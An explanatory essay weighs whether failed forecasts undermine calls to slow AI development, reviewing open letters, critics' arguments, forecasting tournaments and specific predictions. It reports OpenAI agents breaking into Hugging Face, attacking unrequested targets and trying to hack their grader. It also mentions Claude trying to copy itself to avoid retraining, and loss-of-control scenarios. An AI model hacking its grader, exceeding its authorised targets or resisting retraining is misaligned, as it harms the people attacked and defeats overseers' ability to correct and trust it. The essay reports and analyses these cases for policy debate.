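# Should failed forecasts change the case for slowing AI development?

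## The calls for a slowdown and the charge against them

A slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies develop their most capable systems, from a short delay to an indefinite ban. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company heads have asked for one because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which for some of them means everyone's death. Critics say that these people have a record of failed predictions and have kept or raised their confidence after evidence that should have lowered it. The advocates reply that their argument can be right even if they predicted the wrong date.

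An unnecessary slowdown would hold back medicines and economic growth, and might give a lead to any country that declined to take part. If advocates of a slowdown are right about the danger, continuing at full speed would be much worse.

### Frontier models and the fear of losing control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is far from one now. Only a handful of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Early frontier models mostly answered questions, while newer ones also work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

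Programmers write ordinary software line by line. Developers instead train an AI model, adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its outputs score well. They can then watch what the model does, but they cannot simply read from those values what it will do in a situation they never tried. A Google DeepMind researcher who posts as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". The newsletter writer Zvi reproduced the comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

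Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A badly aligned model of modest ability is a nuisance. The worry is about one that can also break into computer networks, copy itself and hide what it is doing, because people might lose control of it, meaning they could no longer correct it or switch it off.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, named two developments that made the worry more concrete in 2026. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which could advance the technology faster than anyone can understand the results. The other was an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader",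 the program that scored their performance. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about the same behaviour in a more capable system.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms every human at nearly all such tasks.

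### What the calls asked for

At least five prominent texts have called for a slowdown in AI development. Their signatories asked for quite different things, though people often speak of a single call for a pause.

The earliest call came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also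 called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, among other measures. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Elon Musk; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has since become one of the sharper critics of those advocating a slowdown.

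A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the request to the very few developers able to train such models, leaving out AI research in general and products already on the market. The institute's staff suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of "more powerful". They conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but hoped competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. The six months were therefore not an estimate of how long it takes to make AI safe.

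In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause or specify a date, a probability or a type of model. Signatories committed themselves only to a ranking of priorities, which helps to explain how Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

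The Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, was far more demanding. Also organised by the Future of Life Institute, it called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no time limit, so the ban could last three years or for ever, depending on what scientists and the public come to think. The ban applies to an ability rather than to the size of a training run, which makes it a kind of capability threshold, a stated ability that triggers safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi, reports that the organisers'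 polling put public agreement at 64%, against 5% for the status quo. Those figures deserve some discount because the campaign was polling on its own proposal.

"Pacing the Frontier" was published in July 2026. Its 1,224 original signatories worked at frontier AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but because of competition they did not ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that each saw the point of slowing down but could not risk doing it alone.

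Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which made it easier for people with doubts to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying that he did not know "whether or when" anyone would need to slow the pace of development. Zvi thought the letter struck the best available balance between making a strong statement and attracting signatories. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had signed the 2023 letter, thought the new one was far too soft. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

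Amodei's essay followed in September 2026, and he did ask for a slowdown in the present tense: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that outsiders can verify what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
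- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

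Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the September essay, but President Trump refused and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some companies have since delayed models on their own.

Amodei rejects the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted, and Soares considers the 2026 employees' letter barely adequate. The term "slowdown advocate" therefore covers people who agree about the danger but disagree about much else, so one advocate's forecast should not automatically be attributed to the others.

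### Who the critics are

Critics call these advocates "doomers," but most of the advocates would rather say that they work on AI safety. The critics have even less in common with one another than the advocates do.

Some critics are officials who want faster development. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main reason, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, was that several companies were competing closely and none had pulled away. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, "now effectively proven wrong". They made these remarks soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, and used them to argue against regulation.

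A second camp doubts current AI but still wants it regulated. Its leading voice is Marcus, who in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the advocates' predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock is criticizing more than missed dates. He says the advocates treat politics as stable and people as game pieces that respond sensibly to good arguments, so the future they imagine keeps failing to arrive. Marcus himself argues that by announcing AGI was near, the advocates gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that the technology was vital, and so sped up what they wanted to slow. He still wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in the British magazine Prospect, makes a related complaint that rules built around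 "a future fantasy" distract from governing the technology already in use.

Historians of alarm look back at earlier predictions of disaster. The best-known academic with this outlook is the political scientist John Mueller, who has argued for decades that experts and governments exaggerate security threats. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to end civilisation and have not. It concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the pattern. This concession matters because a pattern of past alarms cannot show what is wrong with any particular one.

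The remaining critics share the fear but dispute the timing or the remedy. Amodei, one of them, wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Zvi says that until the Hugging Face break-in he too would have called a forced slowdown premature. Neither man takes the early calls as evidence that the danger is imaginary.

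### The argument, and Russell's reply

Sacks and Mock would agree on little in the way of policy, but their complaints fit a common argument. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The advocates' forecasts about AI failed.
2. The failures show that the advocates' picture of AI is unreliable.
3. The case for a slowdown rests on that picture.
4. The advocates have not revised the picture.

Therefore they should reconsider the case for a slowdown.

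Premise 4, that the advocates have revised nothing, is a criticism of how they responded to their errors, and it is what critics mean by "doubling down". If the forecasts failed, and the failures discredit a picture on which the whole case depends, then the case is weaker whether or not anyone has changed their mind. An advocate could also be guilty of doubling down and still be right about the risk.

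The advocates have made several kinds of forecast, and not all of them have clearly failed. Some warned of harm from a particular model or by a particular date, and when the harm did not come, critics could fairly call the warning a false alarm. Others concerned the speed of progress, and even critics disagree about those. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks that those who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", but complains that the promised transformation of the economy and daily life has not followed. From the other side, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having doubted, at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, that AI would get any more intelligent.

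Differing definitions of AGI also make forecasts harder to score. In its 2023 notes, the Future of Life Institute described AGI as competitive with "humanity's best at almost any task", while Altman, Prospect reports, has spoken of replacing a "median" human. A forecast of AGI by a given year could therefore come true by Altman's standard and fail by the institute's.

Russell answers that the advocates' case "isn't about imminence". He is quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews from December 2025. Several other interviewees made the same point. They said critics mock them for predicting that AGI is close, but their case never depended on that prediction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for a lot of people to work on the problem.

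Russell's answer depends on the difference between timing forecasts and conditional risk claims. A timing forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach some level, such as "Companies will build AGI by 2027." A conditional risk claim is an estimate of how likely harm is if a system has a given capability and given safeguards, whatever the date. An example is "A system that can carry out long cyberattacks unaided, with no reliable way to stop it, would probably do great damage." That claim would be just as plausible if 2027 passed without AGI. If the case for a slowdown consists of conditional risk claims, premise 3 is false and the argument fails.

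This reply works well for some of the calls. The extinction statement gives no date, and the 2025 ban would apply whenever superintelligence came within reach. The reply works less well for the 2023 letter, because the Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", though it added that it might be wrong. It works even less well for Amodei. His first reason for slowing is that progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Danger at some point justifies research and preparation, but an advocate of slowing this year needs some view about when the danger might come, and premise 3 is strongest against calls of that kind.

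Advocates of a slowdown are still naming dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, would happen in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes a takeover by May as an outlier even within the AI safety community, where most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

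## Warnings that named a model, a date or a compute limit

When critics say that the advocates' forecasts failed, they are often talking about different kinds of statement. Some advocates predicted an event by a certain year. Others gave a probability, proposed a rule, or described a possible scenario. Any of these can be mistaken, but only the dated predictions are settled once the date passes.

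### How a warning can be wrong

Even after a prediction's date has passed, people can disagree about whether it failed because they disagree about what the forecaster meant. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he later claimed that this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's code. The share came closer to 90% only if one also counted code such as single-use scripts, but most people would not take Amodei to have meant that. So the prediction failed, though AI was already writing much of the code.

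A forecast stated as a probability is harder to refute. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, attacks Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, for putting a 10% chance on AI killing everyone within about ten years. "None of that has come to pass", Jones writes of the industry's various alarms. But Hubinger's estimate implies a 90% chance that AI won't kill everyone in that time, so even ten years without it happening would not refute him. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1% a year, and he would have been about 99% confident that it would not happen in the first year.

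A long run of failed forecasts could change the case for slowing AI development. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 10% chance to each of 29 unrelated events, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of them happened. Nobody can build up a run like that with human extinction. Jones has a better complaint, that people in the industry offer round numbers with little evidence. An advocate ought to be able to explain where a 10% estimate comes from, and waiting ten years would not provide that explanation.

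Someone who proposes a precaution is claiming that it is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule roughly breaks even, yet 999 times out of 1,000 the disaster would not have happened anyway, and the money would seem wasted. The absence of a disaster therefore does not show that the rule was a mistake. It was a mistake if its supporters could have known that the chance was much smaller, that the rule would do little to reduce it, or that the cost would be much higher.

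A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and each added detail makes it less likely that the whole thing comes true. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each will all happen only about 35% of the time. Scenarios nearly always miss somewhere, so it is more useful to ask by how much and in which direction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have done this for their own scenario, AI 2027. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had described.

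A scenario can also leave out something important, which is closer to what Mock has in mind. The example in Marcus's essay is Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. According to this complaint, advocates spent years imagining AI systems that escape their makers' control and gave little thought to what the US government would do with the technology in the meantime. When Amodei would not let Hegseth use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, Hegseth signed a contract with Altman instead. This is a fair criticism of the advocates as political forecasters, but it has little bearing on whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

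### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a much smaller version because its staff worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions over the following months while it studied the problem, and released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

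People now remember OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 as the time a company called a harmless program too dangerous to release. GPT-2 did turn out to be mostly harmless, because it wrote too badly to help propagandists much. But nobody at OpenAI had said it would end the world, or given a date or probability for any harm. When they announced the delay, the staff admitted they were not sure it was the right decision. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common a few years later, once better models were available, so OpenAI seems to have been right about the kind of harm and wrong about which model would cause it.

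The delay was a precaution that did little harm, since it lasted nine months and nobody depended on the model. It probably did more damage to OpenAI's credibility, because some researchers suspected from the start that the announcement was a publicity stunt. Jones calls this kind of publicity "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. The suspicion is reasonable whenever the person giving the warning also sells the product, but it is much weaker when aimed at an academic like Russell.

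The 2023 letter also named a model, GPT-4, but its signatories did not predict that a more powerful system would cause a disaster, or say when one might happen. Companies have since trained many such systems without a catastrophe. The signatories had not claimed that GPT-4 was close to causing one, and critics can fairly say that it was nowhere near. To fault the signatories, a critic has to argue that the harms of a six-month pause would have outweighed its benefits, which is roughly Amodei's objection.

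The extinction statement gives no date either. In spring 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is perhaps the best-known AI pessimist, wrote an essay for Time asking for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions of the time, the most likely result was that everyone would die. That claim is conditional, and nobody has yet built the system that would test it.

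### Compute limits

Some advocates set their limit as an amount of computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total used in a training run is a rough measure of the run's size. Regulators like this measure because a company knows the figure before it starts training, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But the figure is only a loose guide to those abilities, and it becomes looser as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

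In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, defined "Type II" general-purpose models as those trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. It judged that these models could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted their developers to accept outside audits and strict security rules, and to commit to pausing work on any model, or even withdrawing it from use, if they could not prove it "absolutely trustworthy".

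The lower limit was out of date before the report appeared. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI training runs, estimates that Meta used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 2, which it had released for anyone to download in the summer of 2023. A company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so part of The Future Society's proposal was unworkable for some of the models it covered.

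Defenders say that this was a proposal for regulation, not a prediction, and they are right that nobody at The Future Society forecast a disaster. A critic might reply that classing a model as a possible existential threat is a factual claim about what the model could do. That claim is still open to argument at the top of the range, but it looks wrong at the bottom, where a model like Llama 2 is too weak to threaten humanity however badly its developers have aligned it. The error was one of fact as well as policy, but it was moderate, since The Future Society asked for audits and security at that level, not a ban.

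According to one critic, StopAI, a civil-resistance group, used to warn on its website that any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP risked a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to react, ending in human extinction. The critic says the group also demanded that companies delete all such models, and later took the passage down. This account is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the warning is about as clear a false alarm as anyone has found from a group campaigning against AI, because it concerned models that already existed. Millions of people have used models far above that limit for years, and none has taken off in this way.

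Zvi has mocked critics of such thresholds by comparing them to people who see no wolf and so ask why anyone would post a boy to watch the sheep. The comparison works well against people who object to audits or reporting rules, which are ways of keeping watch. It doesn't support StopAI, whose reported demand was closer to eliminating harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

### Hinton's radiologists and Yudkowsky's dates

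Hinton made a famous prediction in 2016 that failed. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated AI forecasts, records that the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown since then and that the profession is short of staff.

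Hinton now calls the forecast "way early". Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reproduces the two reasons he gave in a June 2026 interview. First, he had assumed the number of scans would stay fixed. When AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, hospitals order more of them and still need radiologists. Second, he had generalised from one person, a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans. Most radiologists do much more than that. Hinton thinks he was right about the narrow task of interpreting scans, and says US regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for it.

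Townhall's columnist concludes that if Hinton can be this wrong about a field next to his own, politicians and activists should not be confident enough to regulate. That goes too far, because Hinton was making a forecast about jobs, seven years before he began to warn publicly of catastrophe. But the mistake gives some reason for caution about his judgement, since he was roughly right about the technology and wrong about its effects. Anyone who argues that a dangerous capability would lead to catastrophe has to make a similar inference.

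His later forecast about AI itself has not failed. In 2023 he said that AI would become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043, and the earliest of those dates is still ahead. Within months, critics were accusing him of crying wolf. They can fairly say that his range is very wide, and he should get no credit for accuracy until the forecast comes true.

Yudkowsky's early record looks worse. In a 1996 essay, written when he was a teenager, he argued that once AI reached human level, its speed would double at ever shorter intervals until the Singularity, when progress becomes too fast for humans to follow. The archive's compilers log this as a forecast for 2021, although the passage they quote contains no year. In 2001 he guessed that a "seed AI", a program able to keep improving itself, would go critical between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In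 the late 1990s he had also expected advanced nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction.

His best guess for seed AI was at least sixteen years too early, and his nanotechnology forecast is the only one here that is plainly a failed prediction of human extinction by a certain date. Critics can use these forecasts to show that he has expected runaway self-improvement before, by similar reasoning, and been wrong about when. But the forecasts are not a failed test of the case for a slowdown, because he was then about twenty and wanted to build superintelligence, not stop it. He hoped, among other things, that it would protect people from nanotechnology.

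Yudkowsky has since repeatedly refused to say when he expects dangerous AI to arrive. He may have learned from his mistakes, he may be avoiding predictions that could be proved wrong, or both.

### Looking for the failed predictions

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because people were starting to discount their warnings as companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. At about the same time, a writer who shares the advocates' fears looked for failed predictions, starting with several published accusations of crying wolf, and found that none of the accusers cited one. For example, an opinion article in Forbes treated calls for regulation as if they were forecasts of what would happen without it.

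The writer then asked people on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. People mentioned The Future Society's limits, StopAI, Yudkowsky and GPT-2, but the writer decided that none met the standard. The writer concluded that advocates had sometimes damaged their credibility by proposing limits that were too low, but had not raised false alarms.

This was a weak way to search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of them probably followed the writer because they agreed. The writer also set the bar, admitted that it was high, and then judged the entries. Exaggerations without a dated prediction could not qualify. Readers of the results quickly gave an example. A popular campaigning account had posted about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, told that its developers would retrain it to behave worse, sometimes tried to copy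 itself elsewhere. One of the researchers thought the post gave the impression that Claude had tried to escape in the real world, and he tried to correct it. Another reader thought the post fairly summarized what the researcher himself had written. Critics who complain about alarmism may well mean posts like that one, which contain no forecast.

The search does support the narrower point that, up to then, the people making the accusation had mostly not tried to back it up.

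The archive is a more serious attempt. Patrick Grady started it, according to a notice of the same name in The Living Library, and the total on its home page is 37 records, the earliest from 1958 and the latest from 2026. Its compilers describe their purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", although the site's web address is a play on the boy who cried wolf. They call a record "closed" when the forecast has failed or the forecaster has withdrawn it, and "open" when the date is still to come. The first 18 records cover predictions made between 1958 and 2017, and 17 of them are closed. Sorted roughly by where each person stood on AI risk, those 17 look like this:

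| Who made the prediction | Closed records | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic researchers, futurists, investors and company heads | 12 | Herbert Simon (two, one with Allen Newell), Marvin Minsky (two), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Jeff Hawkins, Vinod Khosla, Chris Urmson, Andrew Ng, Mark Zuckerberg, Masayoshi Son |
| Early theorists of superhuman machines | 2 | I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge |
| People who later became leading voices of alarm | 3 | Yudkowsky (two), Hinton |

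Hinton's record is his forecast about radiologists, and Yudkowsky's are two AI forecasts he made while he wanted superintelligence to arrive. The record closest to a dated prediction of catastrophe is from Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He was not campaigning for a slowdown either. So none of the 17 records is a slowdown advocate's failed prediction of catastrophe, and about two-thirds come from people who were too optimistic about what AI would soon be able to do.

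The later forecasts include more from people who have backed some kind of slowdown. Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and that deadline has passed. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), he said in May 2024 that AGI would come the next year, and late in 2025 he moved the date to perhaps 2026. By 2025 Musk was forecasting the success of his own company, xAI, which makes him an odd representative of people who want AI to slow down, though critics could count his forecasts against them. Jones's list of broken promises has the same problem, since it consists of Bill Gates on the end of spam, Zuckerberg on the metaverse and Musk on landing a man on Mars.

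The archive cannot show how often AI forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out forecasts that came true. Under the rules in *Methodology & scope*, a forecast must name a year or a short window, and one whose date has passed is added only if it failed or the forecaster retracted it. The archive also omits predictions that AI would never do something it then did, so anyone who read only this archive would conclude that people always expect too much of AI. It excludes undated warnings too, and with them most of what slowdown advocates have said.

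Several entries also fit the compilers' own rules badly. Ng said that AI could automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second "either now or in the near future", and the compilers supplied the date 2021. Zuckerberg was describing a goal. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so the machine's failure to appear counts against his forecast but doesn't disprove it. Khosla predicted that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do, and the compilers marked him down partly because the number of doctors had not fallen by 80%, which is a different claim, though he still seems to have been wrong. Because the list mixes several kinds of statement, its length is a poor measure of how badly any one group has done.

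### Warnings that cannot fail

Advocates who stop giving dates invite the opposite complaint, that their warnings can never turn out false because they can always postpone the disaster. Yudkowsky is the obvious target because he thinks an AI might begin to improve itself at any point and overwhelm humanity soon afterwards, but will not say when. Until that happened, there might be no way to tell from events whether he was right.

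One reply is that evidence can count against a warning that gives no date. Suppose someone claims that sufficiently capable models will deceive their developers and resist being switched off unless researchers find a way to prevent it. Researchers can look for early signs of this by giving current models a reason and an opportunity to deceive them and seeing what they do. If models became much more capable over several years and never behaved this way, even when researchers made it easy, the claim would lose support.

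Advocates can also give a range and accept that each year without the predicted event counts against them. Hinton's range ends in 2043. The writer who searched Twitter set an earlier deadline, arguing that it will be fair to say the advocates cried wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity has appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035. Others have made dated forecasts, whether or not they think of them as tests. The archive's open entries include AI 2027, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and a forecast by Hassabis that AGI would take five to ten years from 2024.

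In 2025 Amodei warned that AI "could" eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The forecast is still open, but if unemployment is low in 2030, he will be able to point to the word "could". If he had said how likely he thought it was, people could at least have scored the warning alongside his other forecasts.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to judge by their track record, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Anyone who looks back over them will find only misses, even if some of the forecasters were right that the risk was large. This does not excuse failed forecasts of smaller disasters, which leave plenty of survivors. An advocate who expects serious accidents before an extinction should be able to say roughly what they would look like. Yudkowsky has less to offer a sceptic, since on his view the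 first serious failure might well be the last.

A warning that is too vague to fail does not belong on a list of failed predictions, though it may still deserve very little belief. To judge how much it deserves, a critic can ask the advocate what they would expect to see in the next few years if they were wrong, and give less weight to anyone who has no answer.

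## Forecasts of how fast AI would advance

Most forecasts about AI concern how quickly the technology will improve and do not mention disaster. Enough of them have come due for researchers to compare people who worry about AI with people who don't. Those who worry have predicted the speed of progress more accurately, though most of them also underestimated it. They have done less well at predicting what the progress would lead to.

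### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute ran the tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The participants tried to persuade one another and answered 172 questions, ranging from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to possible catastrophes by 2100.

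By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
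| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought these results about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but still considered each one unlikely. The experts were also generally more worried about AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute held a separate debate on AI risk, everyone on the concerned side was a domain expert and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

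The four results are modest evidence that the experts understood AI better. Improvements in language models produced nearly all of the gains, so the results amount to little more than one surprise, which favors the experts by two and a half to one. Their advantage would multiply to about 65 to 1 only if the four results were independent.

Experts also did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect quick progress in whatever they study, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

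Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

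### Whether better forecasters worry less

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In this tournament, the more accurate participants gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest, so pointing to the better forecasters does not settle the argument. This weakens a common argument against the slowdown advocates, which cites the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk and their proven record. It also means that the experts' success on AI benchmarks does not show that they are right about catastrophe.

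A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill and judgement about risk are unrelated, because the test was weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and a link between skill and anything else is hard to find when nearly everyone is about equally skilled. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, so a cautious person could score well without understanding much. The scores also combined AI with hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so someone could have been excellent on AI and poor on energy without the total showing it.

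Even with a strong correlation, questions about the next three years would still differ greatly from questions about the rest of the century. Forecasters' reasons matter more here than their scores. A superforecaster who thought catastrophe unlikely mainly because AI would improve slowly now has reason to reconsider, but one who expected powerful AI to stay under human control has learned very little from a mathematics benchmark.

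The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters worried about AI had also underestimated its progress before the tournament. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on when AI might reach roughly human ability. Nobody knew how much computation training such a system would take, so she used five guesses from biology, which she called anchors. These included the computation in a human brain and the computation done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. She averaged the guesses, giving more weight to those she found more plausible, and estimated when developers would have that much computation. Her central date was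 in the early 2050s.

Available computation, in Cotra's sense, grows when companies buy more and cheaper chips, and when researchers find methods that get the same result from fewer calculations, which she called algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, finds that she came close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithmic progress would add about 30% a year, and Epoch later estimated it at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a single study of programs that recognise images, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements.

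The computation effectively available grew by a factor of 3.6 a year on Cotra's figures and 10.7 on Epoch's. The error compounds, so closing a trillionfold gap takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. The analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

Nobody has built AGI, so Cotra's date could in principle still turn out right, but it looks far too late because measurements have since shown that one of its inputs was badly wrong. Cotra warned that she had studied this input least, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

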